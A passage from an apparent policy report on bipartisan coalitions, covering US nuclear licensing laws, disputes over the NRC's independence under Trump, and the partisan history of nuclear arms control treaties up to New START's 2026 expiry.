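### Two laws on licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and inspects them for safety. It wrote most of its rules for the large, water-cooled plants of the 1960s and 1970s, and companies with newer designs complained that these rules made approval slow and expensive.

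The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, or NEIMA, became law in January 2019. According to AIP's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*, the law required the NRC to set up a licensing process suited to advanced reactors, created a programme to share applicants' costs, and ended a rule that made the agency raise 90% of its budget from fees. Ten Republicans and eight Democrats co-sponsored it. The Senate passed it by voice vote, so individual votes were not recorded, and the House passed it the next day by 361 to 10.

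The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further by cutting licensing fees for advanced reactors and loosening limits on foreign ownership, among other changes that Grossman, a critic of the act, lists in *ADVANCE Act Pushing Nuclear Power Passes U.S. Congress by Lopsided Margins* (2024). It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who then chaired the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear safety, objected that this requirement changed an agency whose mission had put safety first (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey floor remarks on ADVANCE Act*, 2024).

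The table gives the recorded votes, leaving independents out of the party columns. The Congressional Record (2018) lists NEIMA's opponents. ProPublica's *House Vote 55* and *House Vote 194* give the House figures for 2024, and the Senate figures follow from the absences reported in Corbett's *88-2*.

| Vote | Total | Republicans | Democrats | Party vote difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEIMA, House, December 2018 | 361–10 | 6 against | 4 against | About 1 point |
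| Atomic Energy Advancement Act, House, February 2024 | 365–36 | 199–0 (100%) | 166–36 (82%) | 18 points |
| ADVANCE Act and fire grants, House, May 2024 | 393–13 | 195–12 (94%) | 198–1 (99%) | 5 points |
| ADVANCE Act and fire grants, Senate, June 2024 | 88–2 | 43–0 (100%) | 43–1 (98%) | 2 points |

The Senate's 88 to 2 vote, which supporters like to cite, overstates how much senators agreed on nuclear power. The House had attached the nuclear provisions to a bill that funded local fire departments, and few members wanted to oppose it. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, voted against the nuclear provisions in committee but for the combined bill on the floor. His spokesman told the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* that Merkley would have preferred to keep the two subjects separate but strongly supported the fire grants.

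The February 2024 vote is a better measure because it was on an earlier House version of the ADVANCE Act that dealt only with nuclear power. The party vote difference was 18 points, slightly wider than in the House votes on the 2026 housing law and the First Step Act. The opponents were mostly progressives, including Pramila Jayapal and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Axios' *House passes nuclear licensing overhaul bill* (2024). So nuclear power still had a bloc of critics on the left, though more than four-fifths of House Democrats voted for the bill.

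### The states lift their bans

More than a dozen states had banned or restricted new reactors, often until the federal government found a permanent site for nuclear waste, which it still has not done. Republican legislatures passed the first repeals in the recent wave, in Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021) and West Virginia (2022). Salon (2023) reported that Republican states were adopting more pro-nuclear policies than Democratic states.

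Illinois, a Democratic state, then also lifted its ban on new nuclear plants, though it took three attempts. In August 2023 Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a bill to end the ban, which dated from 1987, saying that it would let in large, expensive plants. That December he signed a version limited to small reactors. Construction unions supported repeal, while the state's Sierra Club opposed it. In January 2026 Pritzker signed a wider energy law that lifted the ban on large reactors as well. California still bans new plants, but in 2022 its Democratic legislature voted to keep its last plant, Diablo Canyon, open for five more years.

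### The quarrel over the regulator

Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s because the agency before it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. No more than three of the NRC's five members can be from one party, and presidents had not interfered with them between appointments.

In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their regulations to the White House before issuing them. In May he signed four orders meant to quadruple nuclear power output. One told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and decide on applications by fixed deadlines. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

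Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the firing illegal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, also criticized it, warning that removing commissioners arbitrarily "threatens to delay America's nuclear energy expansion". The society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that more than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including many senior technical experts.

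There is good evidence that the NRC has lost its independence. An Energy Department lawyer told a meeting in Idaho to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records ProPublica (2026) reviewed. Three serving officials told E&E News that the commission made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department (*How the NRC Lost Its Independence*). Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, denied before Congress that the agency was under attack.

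Whether the loss of independence matters is more debatable. Stein, in the Breakthrough Institute's defence of nuclear expansion, *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. But Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission under Obama, points to Japan, which had no independent regulator before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Congress may be unable to restore the independence Macfarlane wants. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court protects the Federal Reserve from presidents because central banks date back to the founding era, and that the NRC, at just 51 years old, doesn't qualify for the same exception.

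Democratic leaders support faster reactor approvals but have objected to how Trump is speeding them up. In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, sent Nieh 17 requests for information about his rewrite of the rules. They were especially worried about a plan to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But in the same letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also endorsed efficient licensing and new reactors.

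Democratic voters have not obviously turned against nuclear power in response to Trump's embrace of it, although Frances Lee's work on presidents suggests they might. Pew found that the share of Democrats who wanted the government to encourage nuclear power rose between 2022 and 2023 and had not fallen back by March 2026, ten months after Trump's executive orders on nuclear power. Republican support rose more over the four years, so the gap between the parties widened even though Democratic support did not fall.

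### How the coalition stands in late 2026

Pallone had threatened to stop co-operating on nuclear bills over Trump's treatment of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In July 2026 he relented, and a House subcommittee unanimously approved six bills. Portuondo (2026), in *House panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills*, attributes his change of position to Republican support for a Democratic bill and his regard for Nieh's leadership. In September Pallone asked for amendments to two of the bills and said his support depended on openness about safety rules. The full committee approved all six unanimously.

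The bills give each side something it wanted, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. One ends mandatory hearings on uncontested reactor applications. Another, from Democrat Kathy Castor and Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks, gives the Energy Department 24 hours to publish its decisions on the nuclear facilities it authorises. A third, which Democrats had feared would sideline independent experts, lets the NRC's outside panel of safety advisers decline to review matters that don't merit its attention.

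The House passed all six measures in the week after the midterms. Two of the votes were 397 to 2 and 394 to 3 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Even if all the opponents in each vote came from one party, the two parties' levels of support differed by less than 2 percentage points. Much of this agreement had to be negotiated, so the coalition now depends partly on compromise.

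On 12 November the commission adopted its own rule sending fewer licensing decisions to the safety advisers, without waiting for the Senate to act on the bill about them, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*. It had also issued three construction permits for advanced reactors that year, in Wyoming, Tennessee and Texas.

In January, Democrats take over the committees that oversee the NRC. Pallone, who expects to chair the House committee, did not mention nuclear power when he listed his priorities. In the Senate, Sheldon Whitehouse, who sponsored the ADVANCE Act and helped write it, is the senior Democrat on the Environment and Public Works Committee but is likely to move to another. Merkley, who opposed the act in committee, wants the post and might replace him. That Merkley can seek it suggests that Democrats don't punish members for doubting nuclear power.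 Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican and longtime ally of the industry, has already told nuclear companies to befriend the new Democrats (Rorie 2026, *GOP mainstay Fleischmann suggests nuclear advocates befriend new Democrats in Congress*).

*Preventing AI safety politicization* claimed that nuclear regulation had largely escaped partisan opposition, which was a fair description of Congress in 2018. Since 2025 the parties have agreed that the country should build reactors but disagreed about who should control the agency that judges whether reactors are safe.

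### Is agreement easy because so few reactors get built?

A sceptic could say that the coalition's members give up nothing by joining it. In the decade before Pew's 2025 report, only three reactors started up and eight shut down. Few voters had to consider a new one nearby, and energy was among their lowest concerns in Gallup's 2025 survey. The laws made it easier to apply for a licence, and almost nobody objects to that until a company chooses a site.

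The polls partly support this. In March 2026, Gallup found that 53% of respondents opposed building a nuclear plant in their own area and 45% favoured it. Among Democrats, 59% were opposed. The partisan gap was 19 points, almost twice the gap on whether the country should emphasise nuclear power. The history also fits, because the protests of the 1970s came when utilities were building dozens of reactors.

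Yet local opposition has weakened. It exceeded support by 13 to 29 points in five surveys from 2001 to 2007, but by only 8 points in 2026. Illinois is also some evidence against the sceptic's view, since it has more working reactors than any other state and its Democrats still voted to allow more. But people who have lived near a plant for decades may worry less than people who have never seen one, so Illinois is a poor guide to how a town without a reactor would respond to one.

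The permits issued in 2026 will not settle the matter soon. They allow construction but not operation, and Dow, the chemical company whose Texas site would house four of the reactors, has not committed to building them. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says licensing is no longer the main obstacle, and that the pace now depends on getting parts and fuel and managing construction well.

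An accident would test the coalition more severely than a building boom. Safety was the most common reason opponents of nuclear power gave Pew, cited by 44%. A panel convened by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warned in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) that support for nuclear power could fall if the public lost confidence in the NRC. Democrats have already accused Trump of weakening the agency, so after an accident they could blame his administration and still defend the reactors they voted for. Their voters, who were never as keen on nuclear power, might not make that distinction.

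## Did cross-party support for nuclear arms control last?

Nuclear arms control consists of agreements between rival states to limit their nuclear weapons. The most important have been between the United States and the Soviet Union, or Russia after 1991. This case is the closest to AI safety in its aim, because supporters asked a government to hold back a dangerous technology while a rival might press ahead. Civilian reactors never posed that difficulty. Between 1963 and 2003, the Senate approved treaties from presidents of both parties, usually by large margins. The parties had begun to divide long before the last treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

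### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. That November, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts, including many who also voted for Ronald Reagan, backed a freeze. The proposal was simple enough for town meetings to vote on, and in March 1982 more than 150 in Vermont supported it. Several Protestant denominations endorsed the campaign, and in 1983 the Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons. This religious support made it hard to dismiss the freeze as a project of the radical left.

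In the autumn of 1982, ten states held referendums on the freeze. All but Arizona approved it, including Montana and North Dakota, though California did so with just 52% of the vote. The measures could not bind the federal government.

Congress was more partisan. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a revised one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. About 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans voted for it, a difference of 47 points, compared with 17 in the House vote on the First Step Act. The resolution was also weaker than the town meetings had wanted, because an amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month, members who had just supported the freeze helped the House pass funding for tests of the MX, a new long-range missile. In October, the Republican Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

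The Senate version of the nuclear freeze resolution had a sponsor from each party, Democrat Edward Kennedy and Republican Mark Hatfield. But Reagan opposed the freeze and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were behind it. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and activists who went into election work mostly helped Democrats. Reagan then won 49 states, and the freeze campaign faded. Its leaders could hardly have stayed neutral about a president whose policy they wanted to stop, so Reagan was partly responsible for their siding with the Democrats.

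### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

Reagan did move towards arms control. In late 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1982 he opened talks on long-range weapons. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to protesters in America and Europe. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* also reports research finding that public pressure influenced Cold War arms control at every stage. The historian Paul Lettow argues instead that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. It is hard to credit the freeze campaign with the treaty itself, because the campaign was past its peak when Gorbachev took power in 1985. It more plausibly pushed Reagan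 to start talks early and to speak less harshly, though he never accepted a freeze.

### Two senators and the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow soon afterwards and came home doubting that anyone could keep control of roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on help for the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan in mid-November because colleagues were afraid to vote for foreign aid. A Democrat had just won a Senate race in Pennsylvania by urging Washington to look after Americans first.

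Less than two weeks later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan to secure and destroy weapons that had been aimed at the United States. Support differed between the parties by at most about 22 points, even if all eight opponents belonged to one party. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had led a study of what might happen to the weapons as the Soviet state broke up. Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican respected on foreign policy, heard his findings and invited senators from both parties to a breakfast briefing on 21 November, four days before the vote. The final law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget.

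Over the next two decades the Nunn-Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Russia would have retired some of its older weapons anyway, because treaties required cuts and it was short of money, but probably more slowly and less securely.

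Like Idaho's housing committee, legislators studied the problem before their parties took positions on it. They also heard about it from colleagues whom hawks trusted.

### The treaty votes

The table shows how the Senate voted on six nuclear treaties. Most of the party percentages come from *The Ratification Premium* by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz. The paper wrongly puts Democratic support for New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, at 90%. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* records all 56 Democrats in favour. The paper also misdates the votes on START I and the Moscow Treaty.

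| Treaty and year of vote | President who signed it | Total | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party vote difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 91% | 98% | 7 points |
| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| START II, 1996 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 | 91% | 100% | 9 points |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 7% | 100% | 93 points |
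| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 33% | 100% | 67 points |

The difference stayed at 10 points or less on every treaty that a Republican president signed. START II is especially informative because the Senate approved it when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the chamber. They could have denied him a success, but they voted for a treaty that a Republican administration had negotiated.

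Republican support for Democratic presidents' arms control treaties fell between the 1960s and the 1990s. In 1963, 76% of Republican senators and 83% of Democratic senators voted for John F. Kennedy's treaty limiting nuclear tests. In 1997, Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor of the treaty banning chemical weapons. Two years later, all but four Republicans voted against a full ban on nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association, which supports such treaties, wrote that the vote "signaled the end of the long-standing bipartisan approach to arms control".

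That judgement fits treaties from Democratic presidents better than those from Republican presidents, though the Moscow Treaty was easy to support because it had no inspection rules of its own and its limits applied only on the day it expired. No Republican president has sent the Senate a nuclear treaty since, so nobody knows whether Republican senators would still approve one from their own party's president.

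### Why Democratic presidents pay more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain the pattern with a model of bargaining between a president and the Senate. Presidents know more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its promises. When a hawkish president signs a treaty, senators can infer that it is probably safe. They learn less when a dove signs one, because a dove might want the cuts even if the rival was going to cheat.

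A dovish president therefore needs the support of a well-informed, hawkish senator, who can demand something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement still reassures colleagues who know about the bargain, because the senator would have demanded more to support a dangerous treaty.

Jimmy Carter nearly made a similar trade in 1979 to win support for SALT II, another treaty on long-range weapons. Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter announced about 4% in December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that month and he gave up on the treaty. Richard Nixon had also offered new weapons to win support for his 1972 agreements, but he wanted those weapons anyway.

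To win Republican votes for New START, Barack Obama promised a large programme of nuclear modernisation. The main Republican negotiator was Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the fight against the test ban. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in the 2010 midterms, Kyl said the treaty could not be finished that year, and a Senate aide told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up". Kyl voted against the treaty. The promised money may have done more to win over Bob Corker, who voted for it and whose state, Tennessee, has a nuclear weapons plant.

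Obama's allies also tried using Republicans to win over Republican senators. For a long time Lugar was the only Republican senator who had announced his support for New START, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control lobby. It credits James Baker, a former aide to Reagan and Bush, and James Schlesinger, a hawk who had opposed earlier treaties, with making it easier for others to follow. Nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defence endorsed the treaty, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*. Only 13 of the 39 Republican senators who voted supported it.

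Kreps and colleagues admit that their model cannot separate honest doubts about a treaty from a wish to see the president fail, since either would make a senator demand more. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that polarisation and elections explain the opposition to New START better than ideology alone. Part of its evidence is that Obama waited until after the midterms, which made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to vote yes.

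Just before the vote, Pew found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Jeong, a political scientist who studied senators' votes on treaties, thinks that constituents' opinions are unlikely to matter much on an issue that gets so little public attention. Yglesias and Bazelon's idea that low-profile subjects escape party conflict fails here, because senators who want to follow their leaders have little reason not to when voters aren't paying attention.

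### How the last treaty expired

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START stayed in force through Trump's first term, and in 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START's verification system but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. In September 2025 he offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said that day that he wanted a new and better one.

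Most politicians took the positions expected of their parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican who had fought the First Step Act, wrote in *Cotton Statement on Expiration of New START* (2026) that America "is better for it". In a letter from Senator Merkley's office (2026), 18 Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, urged Trump to keep the treaty's limits while negotiating. Senator Edward J. Markey's office had described the signers of a similar letter in October 2025 as bipartisan.

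The parties partly agree on what a new treaty should cover. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) reports growing agreement in Congress that a treaty must include China's expanding arsenal and Russia's new kinds of weapon. In a statement published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, welcomed Trump's interest in a modernised treaty but criticised him for letting the old one lapse.

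Little has followed. Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any negotiation. This omission may be a small opening for talks.

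Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He was attacking Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin more than arms control, but his reaction suggests that even a party that favours treaties might not make it easy for Trump to negotiate one.

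New START outlasted several changes of president, so it is a less clear example of a short-lived policy than Louisiana's prison reforms. But it had an end date, so its opponents only had to wait for it to expire in 2026. An ordinary law like the First Step Act stays in force until Congress repeals it.

### Why Republican support eroded

The most obvious explanation for the decline in cross-party support, the end of the Cold War, does not fit the evidence well. Senators risked less by voting against a treaty once fear of a Soviet attack had gone, but Republicans still overwhelmingly supported START II and the Moscow Treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed. If fear had held the coalition together, the return of open hostility with Russia should also have revived it by now.

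The loss of Republican experts mattered more. Lugar lost his 2012 primary by about 21 points to a challenger who attacked his work with Democrats. New START was only one of the complaints against him, but his defeat did not encourage others to take his place. By 2026 only two of the 13 Republicans who had voted for the treaty, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, were still in the Senate. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a Democratic president without a senator like Lugar or Nunn has nobody who can reassure the doubters. But expertise did not guarantee support for arms control, since Kyl was also an expert and used his knowledge to fight treaties.

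Many conservatives also distrust treaties as limits on American sovereignty. In 2012, 38 Republican senators defeated a United Nations treaty on disability rights, although Bob Dole, their party's former leader, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. But this distrust is selective. In 2022, only one Republican senator voted against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, a treaty commitment that added allies without limiting American weapons.

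Russian violations explain the recent treaty withdrawals better than they explain Republicans' earlier votes against treaties. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, which gave Trump a serious reason to leave it. But Republicans had rejected the test ban 15 years before that accusation. And in 1988, 91% of Republican senators voted for the INF Treaty even though Reagan's officials had accused Moscow of building an illegal radar in Siberia.

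Most of the votes fit the explanation that Republicans trusted Republican presidents to negotiate but stopped trusting Democratic ones. They lost that trust as the parties sorted by ideology and as the Republicans who might have vouched for a Democrat's treaty left the Senate. Treaty violations then gave later opponents a better argument than Kyl had in 1999.

### What kept support longest

Voters have stayed less divided than senators. In a January 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, 86% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats wanted to accept Putin's offer to keep the limits. They differed more on a deal for further cuts, which 72% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans wanted. The figures come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. Nunn co-founded the group, which funded the poll jointly with another advocacy organisation.

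Supporters of both parties agree on the limits, but most still trust their own party more to handle them. Issues & Insights (2026) reported a February 2026 poll in which 84% of each party's supporters preferred their own party on the nuclear issue. Voters overall split evenly, 40% to 40%, so neither party has an advantage. A president can therefore let the limits lapse with little risk of losing supporters who wanted to keep them.

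Among politicians, cross-party support for threat reduction lasted best. Some House Republicans tried to cut the Nunn-Lugar threat reduction programme in the 1990s, but Congress kept paying for it, and in 1996 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to expand it. The programme could appeal to hawks because it destroyed an enemy's missiles without limiting America's own, and to doves because it left fewer nuclear weapons in the world. Funding it also required only ordinary majorities, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate.

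The programme still depended on Russia, which let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, months after it annexed Crimea. By then Congress had also begun, with support from both parties, to withhold money for work inside Russia.

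## What separates the coalitions that held from those that broke?

Housing reform and nuclear power have kept bipartisan support, while prison reform, arms control treaties and climate legislation have lost some or most of it.

The table compares these cases on eight features that might explain the difference. "Partly" means a feature was present only in some years, for some bills or in one party. The entries are judgements, and a reader who knows the cases well could dispute several.

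| Feature | Housing | Criminal justice before 2020 | Criminal justice since 2020 | Nuclear power | Arms control treaties | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side has its own reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Opponents in both parties | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| In-party messengers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Single-issue groups | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
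| Small, separate bills | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Free of claims by a president or party | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Benefits that ordinary voters can see | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Loosens government control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Held | Held | Broke in some states | Held, except on the regulator | Broke under Democratic presidents | Broke |

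The two criminal justice columns are the most useful to compare because many of the same people were pursuing similar reforms in both. The columns differ on only three features, and one of those differences, the turn to smaller bills, should have helped. So the list of features leaves out two important factors, the rise in crime and the change in politicians' incentives.

### Separate reasons for each side

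Nuclear power is the best example of each party having its own reasons for support, because Democratic politicians came to back it once climate change gave them one. But surviving coalitions have this feature partly by definition, and it did not save prison reform in Louisiana. The conservative arguments about cost and redemption were as good in 2024 as in 2017, yet every Republican in the state Senate voted to end most parole.

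Allies who have different reasons for working together can also want different bills. The Pentagon spending coalition faced this problem early. Hurlburt and Polimedio report that its members agreed at a private retreat to work only on the size of the total budget, not on which programmes to cut or what to do with the savings. The agreement kept the members together, but the leaders of both parties later restored the money.

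### Opponents in both parties

When both parties contain opponents, as on zoning, taking a side is politically risky for a leader. But a coalition can hold even when all the opponents come from one party. Only Republicans voted against the First Step Act in the Senate, and only Democrats voted against the February 2024 nuclear bill in the House, yet both bills passed easily.

Whether a coalition holds seems to depend more on who its opponents are than on how they divide between the parties. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) examines an attempt to win evangelical Christians over to climate legislation. Its main lesson is that advocates should find out whether a core group in one party is firmly committed to opposing them. No core Republican group depended on long prison sentences or high military spending, so Republican politicians could change their minds. On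 climate change, coal and oil companies and their allies in business organisations had a lot to lose and could ask the rest of the party for help.

A larger sample supports this. In *The Making of Partisan Issues*, Jochim (2012) traced party voting in Congress on 18 issues from 1975 to 2004. For four issues that the public mostly ignored (agriculture, energy, transport and public lands), she also recorded which groups testified at hearings. The parties voted further apart when the witnesses represented a wider range of interests. By her estimate, a 50% increase in that range was associated with a rise of almost 10 points in partisanship. Between 1988–96 and 1997–2004, for example, environmentalists increased their activity on energy by 84%, and party differences on energy grew by a third. On public lands they cut their activity by 61%, and party differences shrank by 22%.

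The estimate is based on only 58 observations, and groups may send witnesses to hearings where the parties are already fighting. Still, it agrees with what Bean and Teles found using a quite different method.

### In-party messengers, and a failed case that had them

Anyone who studied only prison reform would probably conclude that in-party messengers such as Charles Colson and Pat Nolan were decisive.

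The climate campaign that Bean and Teles describe had such messengers too. In February 2006 a group of evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which called for action on climate change as a Christian duty. The signers included heads of Christian colleges and aid organisations, and Rick Warren, one of the country's best-known pastors. Richard Cizik, the Washington representative of the National Association of Evangelicals, became the public face of the cause. Environmental funders kept their support quiet, as the funders of prison reform had.

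Other conservatives soon put pressure on the signers, and several disowned the effort or quietly dropped the subject. Barrett Duke, who directed policy for the Southern Baptists' political arm, told Bean and Teles that "fiscal conservatives" had been more worried about Cizik than religious leaders were. Colson, who had done the most to make prison reform respectable on the right, also helped discourage the signers. He shared the complaint that Cizik was making it harder for evangelicals to speak with one voice.

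So messengers can't be sufficient, but they may still be necessary, or at least very helpful, because Republican support for Democratic presidents' treaties became harder to find as senators like Richard Lugar left. Bean and Teles add that the climate campaign had famous names but few committed followers. An evangelical organiser told them that opponents could make busy pastors avoid the subject just by starting a public argument, even if they didn't win it. Building a base in the churches would have taken years, and the funders wanted a bill sooner than that.

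### A president or party that claims the issue

Researchers have measured this feature better than any other on the list. Frances Lee's study of Senate votes showed that presidents tend to divide the parties, and the treaty votes and the Common Core are consistent with that finding. Hurlburt and Polimedio fault supporters of the Common Core for letting the standards become so closely associated with Barack Obama that Republicans began calling them "Obamacore".

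Trump claimed credit for the First Step Act, and Biden promoted nuclear power, without losing the other party's votes. Both presidents adopted a policy that the other party already favoured. So did Reagan and the two Bushes when they signed arms control treaties, which most Democrats wanted. Obama and Clinton, by contrast, were promoting their own party's cause when they asked the Senate to approve New START and the test ban. A president may do little harm to a coalition by adopting the other party's policy, and much more by championing their own party's. Such a pattern is easy to find after the fact in a handful of cases, so it needs to be tested on others.

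Jochim offers some support for this. She combined congressional votes on six issues with 452 polls on which party handled an issue better. When voters cared about an issue and trusted one party much more on it, the parties tended to vote more alike, because the less trusted party could not risk a fight. In her simulations, this effect could halve the difference in how the parties voted.

Education is her main example. In the mid-1990s Republicans tried to abolish the federal Department of Education, as Reagan had proposed. By 2000 education was a leading election issue and a weak one for Republicans. The next year Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools, with large majorities in both parties, and George W. Bush signed it. Here public attention brought the parties together, which is evidence against the idea that attention by itself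 breaks coalitions.

### The argument for single-issue groups

In Slow Boring's *The power of a single-issue group*, Matthew Yglesias argues for single-issue groups, starting from the many points at which American government lets opponents block a change. Reforms that harm a few people a lot and help everyone else a little are especially easy to stop. A cause can get past these obstacles if it reaches the top of one party's agenda and that party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but few causes ever do. The alternative is to find committed supporters in both parties.

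A group makes a cross-party coalition harder to hold together whenever it takes a position on another issue. Yglesias thinks YIMBYs would lose many supporters if they also required people to agree with them about schools or policing. In 2025 North Carolina's lower house voted unanimously to end parking requirements, after reformers had removed any connection with public transport or city living. The abortion movements take the opposite approach, and neither side can pass a federal law. According to Yglesias, groups that support abortion rights largely refused to work with the Republican senators Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski on a federal bill, and anti-abortion groups don't try to recruit sympathetic Democrats.

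Yglesias does not want every organisation to work this way. He was replying to a proposal that YIMBYs join a wider movement for better city government, and he would like to see both kinds of group.

The main objection is that a group without a party has little power when parties decide what passes. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* cites Obama's health care law. Nine Republicans had signed on to a similar plan in 2007, but the law passed with Democratic votes alone, while bipartisan efforts on climate change and the federal budget failed.

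Parties can also punish groups that work with the other side. In an interview, *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson said he had heard of party leaders threatening to drop a group's issue unless it stopped. Donating to the party's candidates gives a group little freedom once its issue has become part of the party's brand. Single-issue groups also often have few votes to offer, and Arizona's governor kept a leading reformer's support even after vetoing a housing bill.

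But *Polarizing Pluralism*, an academic paper on interest groups, points out that loyalty to one party is worth less when that party may soon lose power. Crosson also finds that coalitions of Republican and Democratic groups are at least as effective as they used to be. They are harder to assemble, so legislators learn more from their support. The health care law is a poor model for most causes, because few can expect a party to spend a whole year of unified government on them.

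The cases only partly support Yglesias's argument. Housing fits it well, but the nuclear freeze campaign also had a single demand and ended up working mostly for Democrats. The First Step Act owed much to organisations that took positions on many other issues, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Conservative Union, which co-operated on this subject despite opposing each other on most others. It may be enough for the coalition itself to stick to one issue while its members work on others.

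### Small bills and visible benefits

Small bills give opponents less to object to. In 2023 the big housing plans in New York and Colorado failed, but Vermont's passed easily. Kahn and Furth report that Arizona's Senate voted down a large housing bill, that supporters then divided it into smaller ones, and that only one modest, unrelated measure became law.

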